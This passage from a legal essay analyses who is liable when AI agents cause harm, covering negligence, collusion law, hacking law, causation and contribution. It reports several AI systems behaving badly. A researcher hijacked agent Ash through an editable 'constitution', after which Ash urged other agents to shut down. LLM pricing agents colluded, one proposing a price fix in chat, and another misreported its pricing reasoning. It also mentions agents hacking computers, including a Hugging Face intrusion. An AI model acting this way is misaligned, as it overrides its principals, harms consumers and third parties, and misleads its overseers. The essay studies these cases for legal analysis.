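Trading programs follow fairly narrow rules. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what language-model agents do with broad powers. They set up six agents on OpenClaw, the software in the gym incident, and gave each one its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and the ability to run commands. Four agents ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord, while the other two ran Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents for two weeks, and many tried to make them misbehave.

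Several of the failures involved more than one agent:

- A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Along the way they designed a protocol for working together, which nobody had requested.
- In an earlier exchange with Ash, Flux treated its own previous messages as coming from a second copy of itself, and posted its source code publicly so that the two could compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes. Ash identified the mistake but did nothing about it.
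- Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" kept in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added instructions to it. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the document on to another agent without anyone telling it to.
- The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, received an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. Both rightly rejected it. But they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts that had supposedly been stolen, and each took the other's agreement as further support.

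The third of these is an attack, and the fourth did no damage, though it is a good real example of two agents on one model sharing a blind spot. Only the first two are candidates for interaction harm. Even the nine-day conversation began with a person's instruction that set no stopping point, and 60,000 tokens is only about as much text as a short novel. Flux's confusion about its own messages is the clearest case of something that could not have happened to an agent working alone, but it is also arguably a plain malfunction, since no sensible specification would have an agent mistake itself for another.

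The contact between agents also did some good. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers on a machine with a different set-up. Doug also warned Mira that a researcher who had asked both of them to move files seemed to be probing their defences, and Mira became more cautious. So a company can't make its agents safe just by cutting them off from each other, because it would lose these warnings too.

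The study provides limited evidence about responsibility. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occur, and people started most of the agents' actions. The researchers leave open whether the owner, the person who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent should answer for the results. The study does bear on foreseeability, because a company that lets its agents talk to each other indefinitely can no longer say that nobody had thought of endless loops.

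The study's idea of testing for loops came from an incident in which two agents seemed stuck replying to each other, and their alarmed owner took one down. As in the Flash Crash, a person later turned out to be involved. A user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going.

### When one agent chooses the others

In all these cases, people could say which systems were involved. That is harder when an agent chooses which other agents to work with as it goes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that produces a financial report by having three other agents search for information, read company filings and do the calculations. Each of the three could come from a different company.

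Suppose a plant nursery's agent, A, looks after a greenhouse. One cold evening A searches a public directory, picks a forecasting agent, B, and a heating agent, C, and passes B's forecast to C. B gives temperatures in Fahrenheit and C expects Celsius, as their documentation states. B forecasts 30 degrees, which is just below freezing in Fahrenheit but hot in Celsius. C leaves the heating off, and a customer's orchids die.

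Writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, Srinivasan argues that three legal doctrines struggle with cases like this.

The first is the component-parts rule in American product liability. Under section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a company that sells a component is liable for harm from the finished product only if the component was defective, or if the company took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. The maker of a sound valve is therefore not normally liable when somebody else fits it into a badly designed boiler. That is fair to the valve maker, because the assembler chose the parts and knows the whole machine.

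B and C are like valves that work properly, and neither of their developers had any part in combining them. The customer therefore needs an assembler to sue. Srinivasan points out that A's developer never specified which components A would use, and that A assembled them by itself, in real time. A court would have to decide whether the developer still counts as the assembler.

It probably could. A's developer didn't choose B or C, but it designed a product to choose and combine other agents, and checking that they use the same units is an obvious part of that task. American law does not always require a manufacturer to have chosen the dangerous part. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had delivered ships' equipment without asbestos, which the US Navy added later. The Supreme Court held that, under maritime law, a manufacturer must warn of the danger if its product requires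 a part that it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to make the whole dangerous, and if it has no reason to think users will realise this. The comparison is imperfect because the danger from an unknown agent is less specific than the danger from asbestos. A would also have to count as a product.

The second doctrine is employer-type liability, which Srinivasan says requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions. When A hires B and C, nobody at the nursery has authorised anything B or C does, and the nursery may not know they exist. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Srinivasan says it does not specify which of several companies loses that defence, but this criticism seems wrong, because the statute removes the defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. It does not decide which of them was at fault.

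The assumption that only one principal can be liable also has exceptions. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate working in an English factory damaged the sprinkler system and caused a flood. Two firms had shared control over his work, and the Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable. The bigger obstacle, described earlier, is that vicarious liability depends on a person committing a wrong, and software can't commit one.

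Joint liability, the third doctrine, lets a victim pursue several wrongdoers for one loss, but the victim must first identify some of them. Srinivasan thinks this will often be nearly impossible because most multi-agent systems keep no record of what passes between agents. Srinivasan therefore calls traceability the crux of the problem and wants the law to require a log of every handover and a verifiable identity for every agent.

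Logs would help the nursery's customer, who otherwise might never hear of B or C. A perfect log would show that B sent "30", A passed it on, and C interpreted it as the temperature of a warm evening. Everyone would then know how the orchids died, but B's and C's makers would both still say, correctly, that their agents had worked as documented. Better records don't settle whether anybody was careless, which is often the hard question when harm comes from agents interacting.

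Srinivasan's last proposal does address that question, suggesting that lawmakers could write rules for sharing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the agent that chose the others is mainly responsible, unless the developer proves otherwise. That presumption looks right in the greenhouse case, but it would look less fair if the developer had supplied A with a list of tested partners and the nursery had switched the list off to save money.

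### Connecting to strangers as a choice

Nobody at the nursery chose B or C, but a person or company decided that A could use any agent it found and act on the results without asking. They could have decided otherwise, and a court can ask whether their decision was reasonable.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) defend a general version of this reply in *Operational Agency*. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy masses of copyrighted material. They agree that such layers of software make human fault hard to see, but argue that courts can use an AI system's observable features as evidence of the human choices behind its operation. For example, its safety features can show how much care people took in building it.

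In the greenhouse example, that evidence would concern A's freedom to connect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest precautions for markets in which agents trade with one another, such as giving agents access to outside data only through vetted gateways and having a person approve outputs before they affect the real world. These precautions are meant for large future networks, so a court should not treat them as the minimum for every nursery. Even so, they show that an agent can be built with limits on what it connects to.

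Connecting agents the way everybody else does counts in a defendant's favour, but the defendant can still be liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. The appeals court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

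The reply shouldn't imply that every connection to a stranger is careless, since most online business depends on dealing with strangers. Whether a connection is careless depends on how much an agent can do on a stranger's word. Nobody would object if A had used an unknown forecaster to suggest when to water the garden. Letting an unknown forecaster decide whether tropical plants get heat on a freezing night is different, particularly when a text message to the owner would have been enough.

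The reply also works less well where agents never connect. The two booksellers exchanged no messages and had no arrangement with each other. They sold in the same shop and watched the same page. Since companies in such cases have no partners to vet, it is better to ask whether each put sensible limits on its own agent, such as a maximum price for a book or a minimum price for a sale of futures. Companies can set those limits without knowing who else is in the market.

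### The slot that everyone confirmed

In the interaction version of the cold-storage example, Y and Z each replied that no delivery or collection was due. They took X's request and each other's replies as confirmation that the slot was free, so they cancelled the rival's booking. The carriers can argue that waiting for another firm's agent to confirm is more cautious than having no check.

The messages they accepted as confirmation gave no information about whether anything was in the store. Goods in a cold store have usually arrived already, and often nobody has yet asked for them back, so Y and Z would have sent the same replies about a full slot as about an empty one. X's request was based on those replies. Each carrier knew that its own agent answered from a schedule and had no reason to think that the other agents had looked inside.

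A proper check would have been cheap. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Courts rarely apply this test with actual numbers, but if a call to the store costs $5 and a mistake costs $90,000, the call is worth making whenever the chance of a mistake is more than one in 18,000. A rule that doesn't distinguish full slots from empty ones will fail far more often than that.

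Both carriers therefore fell below the standard of care. As in the misuse version, the case against Z's carrier is stronger, because it had not yet collected the goods. But Y's carrier had no evidence that anyone had taken the goods out, which should also have prompted a call.

The wholesaler was probably careless too, though this is more arguable, since it can say that X only made a request and the carriers were free to refuse. But X asked for a competitor's slot, and an employee who told two carriers that someone else's space was free without checking would have been careless. The wholesaler set up an agent that could do the same thing and did not make it ask the store first.

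A firm that built one of the three agents is at fault only if the confirmation rule came with its product, or if it sold the product for use with other companies' agents but tested it only on its own. An afternoon's trial with three agents and one full slot would have exposed the problem.

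## Rules that require intention, knowledge or agreement

Many rules depend on what people meant, believed or agreed to, although the negligence claim against the carriers did not. Fraud requires a lie told knowingly or recklessly, most serious crimes require intention or something close to it, and a cartel requires an agreement.

These rules separate misuse, error and interaction more sharply than negligence does. In the misuse version of the cold-storage example, the manager wanted to ruin the rival, so he had the state of mind that the strictest rules require. In the error version, everyone believed they were cancelling booking 0417, so nobody intended to harm the rival. In the interaction version, nobody at the three firms was thinking about the rival's goods.

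### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The leading case on programs that make contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by its own estimate, placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. It placed these orders using a program that took its prices from other exchanges.

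On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The consequences took six days to develop:

1. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The existing orders gradually ran out.
2. On 19 April the exchange's software checked whether customers who had borrowed ether could still repay it. It valued their debts at the prices then on offer, which had become abnormal, and calculated that two customers could not.
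3. The software automatically bought ether for those customers at the best price available.
4. The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software had too few orders to calculate a price from, so it had used a preset fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether.

The normal price of one ether was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades the customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the normal price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible.

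Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A party can get out of a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew about the mistake. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no human on either side knew about these trades until they were over.

Four of the five judges therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known. Both sides' programs were deterministic, so B2C2's software could only do what he had written. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They considered his knowledge up to the moment of the trades, so that a programmer who noticed a fault and let the software keep running could not benefit from it.

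Boonen had included the fallback mainly to keep the software running when it had no orders to work from. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, and he learned of Quoine's fault only afterwards. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange was working, which was not a term of the contract, and it ruled for B2C2.

Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because a programmer would have to know in advance that every trade at a certain price must be a mistake. The majority replied that the traders had chosen a system in which nobody reviewed trades before they became binding,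 and could have bargained for a right to review them.

Quoine made an error by forgetting an update, and the trades then resulted from an interaction between programs that worked as their makers intended. If Boonen had chosen the price hoping to profit from a malfunctioning exchange, B2C2 would probably have lost, even though the trades would have been identical.

IMDA's working group thought it an open question whether the majority's test applies to AI agents, whose behaviour nobody writes in advance. Suppose B2C2 had told a language model only to trade profitably. The model detects that other offers have vanished, outputs a note that the exchange seems to be broken, and sets its price at 10 bitcoin. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would keep the money because no programmer chose that price or thought about broken exchanges, and its position would be stronger the less its staff had specified.

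Mance's test suits such a system better, because it doesn't depend on a programmer's thoughts. The group objected that traders could not rely on a deal until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable. That uncertainty is a small problem when the price is 250 times the market rate, but a serious one when it is 20% too high. The test would work best if courts applied it only to prices that no informed trader could take seriously.

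### High prices without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which also require some form of contact. A business that watches its competitors and decides alone not to undercut them normally breaks neither law.

There is a practical reason for this. If two petrol stations face each other, each owner can see that the other would match any price cut within an hour, so both may keep their prices high without discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion. It hurts drivers as much as a cartel does, but a court can hardly order an owner to ignore the prices posted across the road.

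Misuse is again the easy case. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon's marketplace. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and used programs to carry out the agreement. The law is harder to apply when software learns to keep prices high though nobody has agreed on prices.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this can happen. They simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each left its pricing to a program that learned by trial and error. The program chose from 15 prices and remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous period. Its method, Q-learning, keeps a score *Q* for each price *a* in each situation *s* and updates the score after every period:

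Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit just earned, and the last term is the best score available in the new situation, *s′*. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets the weight given to future profit, with a standard value of 0.95. The formula has no term for cooperation, and the programs could not communicate.

The researchers measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

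Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0% under full competition and 100% when the firms together earn as much as a single monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the most closely studied setting, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, so that punishment mattered less, Δ fell to 16%. The programs had learned a strategy that economists recognise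 as collusion.

They also learned slowly, needing about 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings. That is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily. Critics also pointed out that competitors could exploit a program while it was learning.

Language models don't have to learn a market from nothing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in much the same market for only 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating or avoiding price wars. Prices still rose well above the competitive level. One version of the instructions added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and another merely repeated the importance of profit. The version that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's.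 The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

More recent work suggests the result depends heavily on how firms set up their agents. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Conventional learning programs ended near competitive prices in 25 of 28 pairings. Language models that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary and assigned probabilities to a range of prices for many periods at a time moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, also from 2026, adds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the less patient agent gains more from undercutting.

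These simulations don't show how often real sellers' agents behave this way, but they do show that a firm could help keep prices high while giving its agent an instruction that any shopkeeper might give an employee. In that case, a plaintiff would have no agreement to prove.

American courts and legislatures have dealt mostly with a different situation, in which competitors buy the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected hotel guests' claim that Las Vegas hotels had broken section 1 by each licensing the same company's pricing software. The guests did not allege that the hotels had pooled confidential data, and on appeal they no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with each other. The Justice Department did allege shared data in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025,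 RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' current private data to set rents.

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's price. Plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions, which makes it easier to begin a lawsuit. New York passed a narrower law in 2025 that prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents through software that coordinates rents among several landlords.

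None of this clearly covers two firms that each run their own agent and never make contact. The situation is less clear if both agents use the same language model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this possibility in theory. The model might count as a common algorithm in California, but a plaintiff would still need to prove an agreement or coercion. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but in *Ethyl* (1984) an appeals court required it to show either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of any legitimate business reason, and wanting more profit is a legitimate reason.

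Agents may also make what looks very much like an agreement. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes simulated sellers with an optional chat channel and the single goal of maximising profit. One agent proposed that they all ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut. Human sales managers who exchanged that message would have exposed their employers to prosecution. The law is unsettled on whether software can make an unlawful agreement for a company, but a company that read the messages and kept taking the profits would find it hard to deny joining in.

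### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to someone who intends to gain access and knows that the access is unauthorised. A person who recklessly impairs a computer can also commit an offence under the 1990 Act, but only if they know that their act is unauthorised.

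A person who orders an agent to hack a bank satisfies these rules as easily as one who types the commands. A technician who mistypes an address and connects to a stranger's server does not satisfy them. If a user asks an agent to book a gym class and it hacks the gym's computers, the user intended only a booking, and the agent has no state of mind that a court would recognise.

Prosecutors don't always have to show that the defendant intended the whole result. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers across the early internet. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines around the country. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, though not the damage. A company whose AI agent breaks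 into a computer without being asked to differs from Morris because the company did not choose to gain access.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. This is plausible for hacking prosecutions. It is less convincing for compensation, because negligence does not require intention, although a negligence claim can fail for other reasons.

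Knowledge can sometimes replace purpose. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), an English jury may find that a defendant intended a result if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew this. Suppose Company Y, Alice's provider, learned from its tests that its agent would break into a computer about once a day. Y would then know that the agent would almost certainly break into somebody's computer tomorrow.

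For intentional torts, the American Restatement treats this kind of knowledge as intention only when the harm is almost certain to happen to a particular person or a small group. A company that builds a hundred skyscrapers can be nearly certain that a worker will die on one of them, but nobody thinks it intends the death. The case against Y would be much stronger if Y learned that its agent kept breaking into one gym's system and left the agent running.

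That reasoning also applies to the Hugging Face intrusion, where OpenAI's staff had not told the models to attack Hugging Face. Evidence that the staff expected some escape during testing would support a claim of carelessness, but it would not show that they intended the attack.

### Attacks on civilians

International law separates the guilt of individuals from the responsibility of states, and intention and knowledge matter much more for individuals. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to attack a crowded market commits that crime just as if he had used artillery, even if the drone picks the moment to fire.

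If the commander instead sends the drone against a tank and a faulty sensor makes it hit a bus, he has not committed this crime, because he intended a lawful attack. He may be guilty if he knew that the drone often confused buses with tanks and used it on a busy road anyway. In *Galić* (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for a wilful attack on civilians. A conviction would be harder at the International Criminal Court, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

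Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes they knew or should have known about. But this rule applies only if someone under their command commits a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of the deaths such weapons cause.

Escalation between opposing systems is even harder to prosecute under rules that require intention. In a hypothetical case, two navies patrol a strait with autonomous boats. One navy's boats fire warning shots at any vessel that comes within 500 metres. The other's treat gunfire within a kilometre as an attack and shoot back. A current pushes two opposing boats too close together, and the exchange of fire kills the crew of a fishing boat. The commanders on both sides approved rules that looked defensive, and none of them wanted a battle. The RAND Corporation's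 *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reported a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players did not intend.

The states involved have a harder time avoiding responsibility. Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles contain no general requirement of intention. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including deploying weapons, even when they exceed their orders.

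Whether there was a breach depends on the obligation. Armed forces must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a navy that never tested how its boats would respond to foreign ones may have broken that rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake also breaches the ban on attacking civilians. States sometimes pay without settling the question. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

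Intention can still matter when a state claims self-defence against another state. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected such a claim by the United States, partly because nobody had shown that a mine that hit one ship was laid specifically to harm that ship. A navy might therefore have no right to retaliate if its boat comes under fire because automatic rules clashed.

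### Inferring intent or attributing it to a principal

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat an agent's goal-directed behaviour as a proxy for intent. For example, if an agent tries six ways to get into a locked database, moving to the next each time one fails, a court could conclude that it was aiming to get in. The court would then trace that aim to the people who built, configured or instructed the agent. Mukherjee and Chang compare this with the doctrine of innocent agency, under which an adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft.

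The comparison works best when someone wanted the theft, because an agent's persistence is evidence of what the system was pursuing, not of what any person wanted. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents responded to price cuts by cutting their own prices, as a cartel might, but their instructions mentioned only profit. To connect the behaviour to a person, a court would need more evidence, such as proof that a manager saw the pattern and chose to let it continue.

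A court should treat an agent's written reasoning as a lead to check against the agent's actions, because monitoring that reasoning would catch some agents and miss others. Fish and colleagues showed that written reasoning can affect behaviour. When they replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. But Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models and found that honest reasoning and competitive pricing did not go together. The most collusive model accurately reported its intent to cooperate but misrepresented how it reached its prices. The model that described its pricing process most accurately also charged more than the competitive price.

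Another approach is to attribute the agent's conduct to its principal, the person or company it works for. IMDA's group thought courts could do this when an agent followed its instructions, since it was carrying out somebody's intention. Attribution is harder when the agent departs from its instructions. Mukherjee and Chang point to a Roman precedent for distinguishing the two cases. A master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered a slave to make, but for other deals he was liable only up to the value of the fund he had let the slave manage.

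Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue for objective standards that don't require anyone to examine an AI's internal workings. One option is to presume that people who use AI intend its reasonably foreseeable consequences. This may be fair when deciding who should compensate a victim, but it is much harder to justify in criminal law, where the requirement of intention protects people from prison and disgrace for results they neither wanted nor expected. If defendants could not rebut the presumption, applying it would amount to punishing careless people as if they had intended the harm.

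Knowledge is also hard to attribute when several parties each hold part of it. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), an English estate agent praised a bungalow without knowing about its history of subsidence. The owner knew about the subsidence but not what the agent had said. The buyers' claim for fraud failed because the court would not combine two innocent states of mind into a dishonest one. American courts have sometimes been more willing to combine knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees of the bank knew.

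In the interaction version of the cold-storage example, Y's carrier had a record that the rival's goods had gone into the store, and Z's carrier had no record that they had come out. Anyone with both sets of records would have known that the slot was probably full. If one company had run both agents, a court might follow the American case and treat that company as knowing this. But the carriers are separate businesses, and neither had the other's records. Combining their knowledge would treat each carrier as knowing something it had only failed to find out.

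## Dividing responsibility among several contributors

When several firms have been careless, a court has to decide whether each caused the loss and how much each should pay. The but-for test can lead to the wrong conclusion about causation, and it doesn't determine how to divide the damages among the firms.

### When either of two acts would have been enough

In the interaction version of the cold-storage example, either carrier's cancellation was enough by itself to make the store remove the rival's goods. Y's carrier can therefore argue that the food would have spoiled anyway because Z cancelled too, and Z's carrier can argue the same about Y. Under the but-for test, neither carrier caused the loss, but the wholesaler did, because the carriers would not have cancelled if its agent, X, had not asked. The carriers would therefore pay nothing, even though they are the two firms that most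 clearly should have phoned the store.

Courts generally refuse to excuse two contributors just because either one's act alone would have caused the harm. In *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002), the English judge Donald Nicholls described two people who separately search for a gas leak with lighted candles and cause an explosion. The but-for test would excuse both, but he thought a court could still hold them liable. Similarly, under section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, American courts treat two acts as causes if each would have caused the harm by itself at the same time.

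The law professor Richard Wright developed a more general test, called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. X's request and Y's cancellation were together enough to spoil the food, but the request alone was not, so Y's cancellation counts as a cause. Z's cancellation counts for the same reason. The test identifies causes but can't determine how to divide the cost of the harm among the contributors.

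The but-for test sometimes still works once the court decides what a careful defendant would have done. Suppose Y's carrier had phoned the store and learned that the goods were there. If it had silently refused X's request, Z's cancellation would still have ruined the food. But if it had also told X and Z that the slot was full, they would presumably have stopped, which makes the carrier's failure to phone a but-for cause. The rival's lawyers should therefore argue that any careful carrier would have passed the news on.

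### Material contribution to damage

Material contribution to damage is another alternative to the but-for test in English law. Mishcon de Reya explains that it applies when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. The claimant then only has to show that a defendant's breach contributed materially. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why courts could not use this approach for harms caused by AI.

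*New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and the other run by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together the discharges push the pollution above a threshold. The doctrine may not be needed here. If neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, each was necessary, and the but-for test already covers both plants.

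Suppose three plants each discharge 60 units of waste into a river, and fish die once it contains 100 units. No single plant's waste was necessary to kill the fish, because the other two discharged enough, and none was sufficient, because 60 units alone would have done nothing. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), the UK Supreme Court used a similar example, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff although 13 or 14 would have been enough. The court thought it appropriate to call each person's push a cause. St John's Chambers' *Material contribution* notes that the court approved an analysis by the law professor Jane Stapleton.

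The cold-storage example differs because each cancellation was sufficient once X had made its request. The doctrine as Mishcon de Reya words it would not cover the carriers. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes it more broadly, as covering a harm that would have happened in any event. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) requires only that the damage would not have occurred without the wrongdoers' collective action, a test that would also cover the carriers. The broader reading is better, since a carrier shouldn't escape liability just because its own cancellation was enough to do all the damage.

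The English cases are unsettled, however. In *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), a worker with Parkinson's disease blamed a solvent he had used in his job. The Court of Appeal held that material contribution can apply to an indivisible injury, one that a court cannot split into parts caused by different people. One judge gave the example of a patient who has 100 units of a type of brain cell and falls ill after losing 70. A court could easily find a material contribution if the solvent destroyed 35 units, but the answer is less obvious if it destroyed one. The worker lost because nobody could say whether the solvent had destroyed none, 70 or something in between.

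In *Holmes*, the court also stated that a material contributor to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a note on the case in a Cambridge law journal, criticises this because a defendant could have to pay in full however uncertain the size of its contribution. The court deliberately left open what happens when there are several wrongdoers or when the causes were more than sufficient, which are the questions the two carriers raise.

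Material contribution differs from the exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientific evidence could not establish whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed the workers to succeed by showing that each employer had materially increased the *risk*. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce thinks this approach could extend to AI. It would suit a case where one of several agents leaked a password and nobody can discover which. The carriers' case does not need the exception because both agents are known to have cancelled.

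### Paying the victim and sharing the cost

If two agents delete different files, a court can make each deployer pay for the files its own agent deleted. Spoiled food is harder to divide, because a court cannot attribute any particular pallet to Y's cancellation or to Z's. English law normally makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable for indivisible harm, so the rival can collect the whole $90,000 from any careless firm, but no more than that in total.

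The firm that pays can then sue the others for a contribution. Under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court orders whatever contribution is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage. Judges consider how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage and how blameworthy that conduct was.

Suppose a judge assigns 40% of the responsibility to Z's carrier, 35% to the wholesaler and 25% to Y's carrier. These figures are illustrative, but Z's carrier has the largest share because the case against it is stronger. If the rival collects $90,000 from Z's carrier, that carrier can recover $31,500 from the wholesaler and $22,500 from Y's carrier, which leaves it paying $36,000.

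If Y's carrier is bankrupt and can't pay its $22,500, the rival is still paid in full under joint and several liability. The court can divide the unpaid amount between the two solvent firms in proportion to their shares, so that Z's carrier pays another $12,000 and the wholesaler another $10,500.

Under proportionate liability, by contrast, each wrongdoer pays only its own percentage. The rival would receive $67,500 and lose the rest. Many American states have moved towards proportionate liability, partly because joint liability can make a rich defendant with a small share of the fault pay the other defendants' shares. Joint liability seems fairer for harm from interacting agents, at least when the victim did nothing wrong. The deployers chose to connect their agents to other firms' agents and can check those firms' finances or insurance, but the rival never knew that the agents were communicating.

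A defendant may also have to pay first for a fault that was entirely someone else's. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust (a public body that runs hospitals) that buys a defective AI diagnostic tool. The Trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty, but it can seek a contribution from the tool's developer. It may not have to wait for a trial before claiming. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Supreme Court addresses recoverability of voluntarily incurred loss* discusses *URS v BDW* (2025), in which a property developer that had repaired unsafe buildings could claim contribution without a prior judgment or settlement. Contracts between the parties can limit these claims or rule them out.

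### When the victim was careless too

The victim's contributory negligence can also reduce what the defendants owe. Mishcon de Reya reports the Taskforce's example of a driver who asks an AI system to plan a route. If the driver follows the route knowing that it has serious hazards another road would avoid, a court will probably reduce the driver's damages. Mills & Reeve add that courts are less likely to find that people who use AI outside business were careless.

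When there are several defendants, an English court makes this reduction before dividing the remaining damages among them. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1989), two cars hit a pedestrian who had walked into the road against a red light. The House of Lords held that the judge should first have compared the pedestrian's conduct with that of both drivers together. If the rival in the cold-storage example had ignored inquiries about whether it still needed the slot, a court might reduce its damages by 20%, to $72,000. All three firms would be jointly liable for that smaller sum.

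American rules can be much harsher on victims. In most states, a victim who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing, and a few states still refuse any compensation to a victim who was careless at all. These rules matter a great deal for users of AI systems, who are often supervising the system that injures them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

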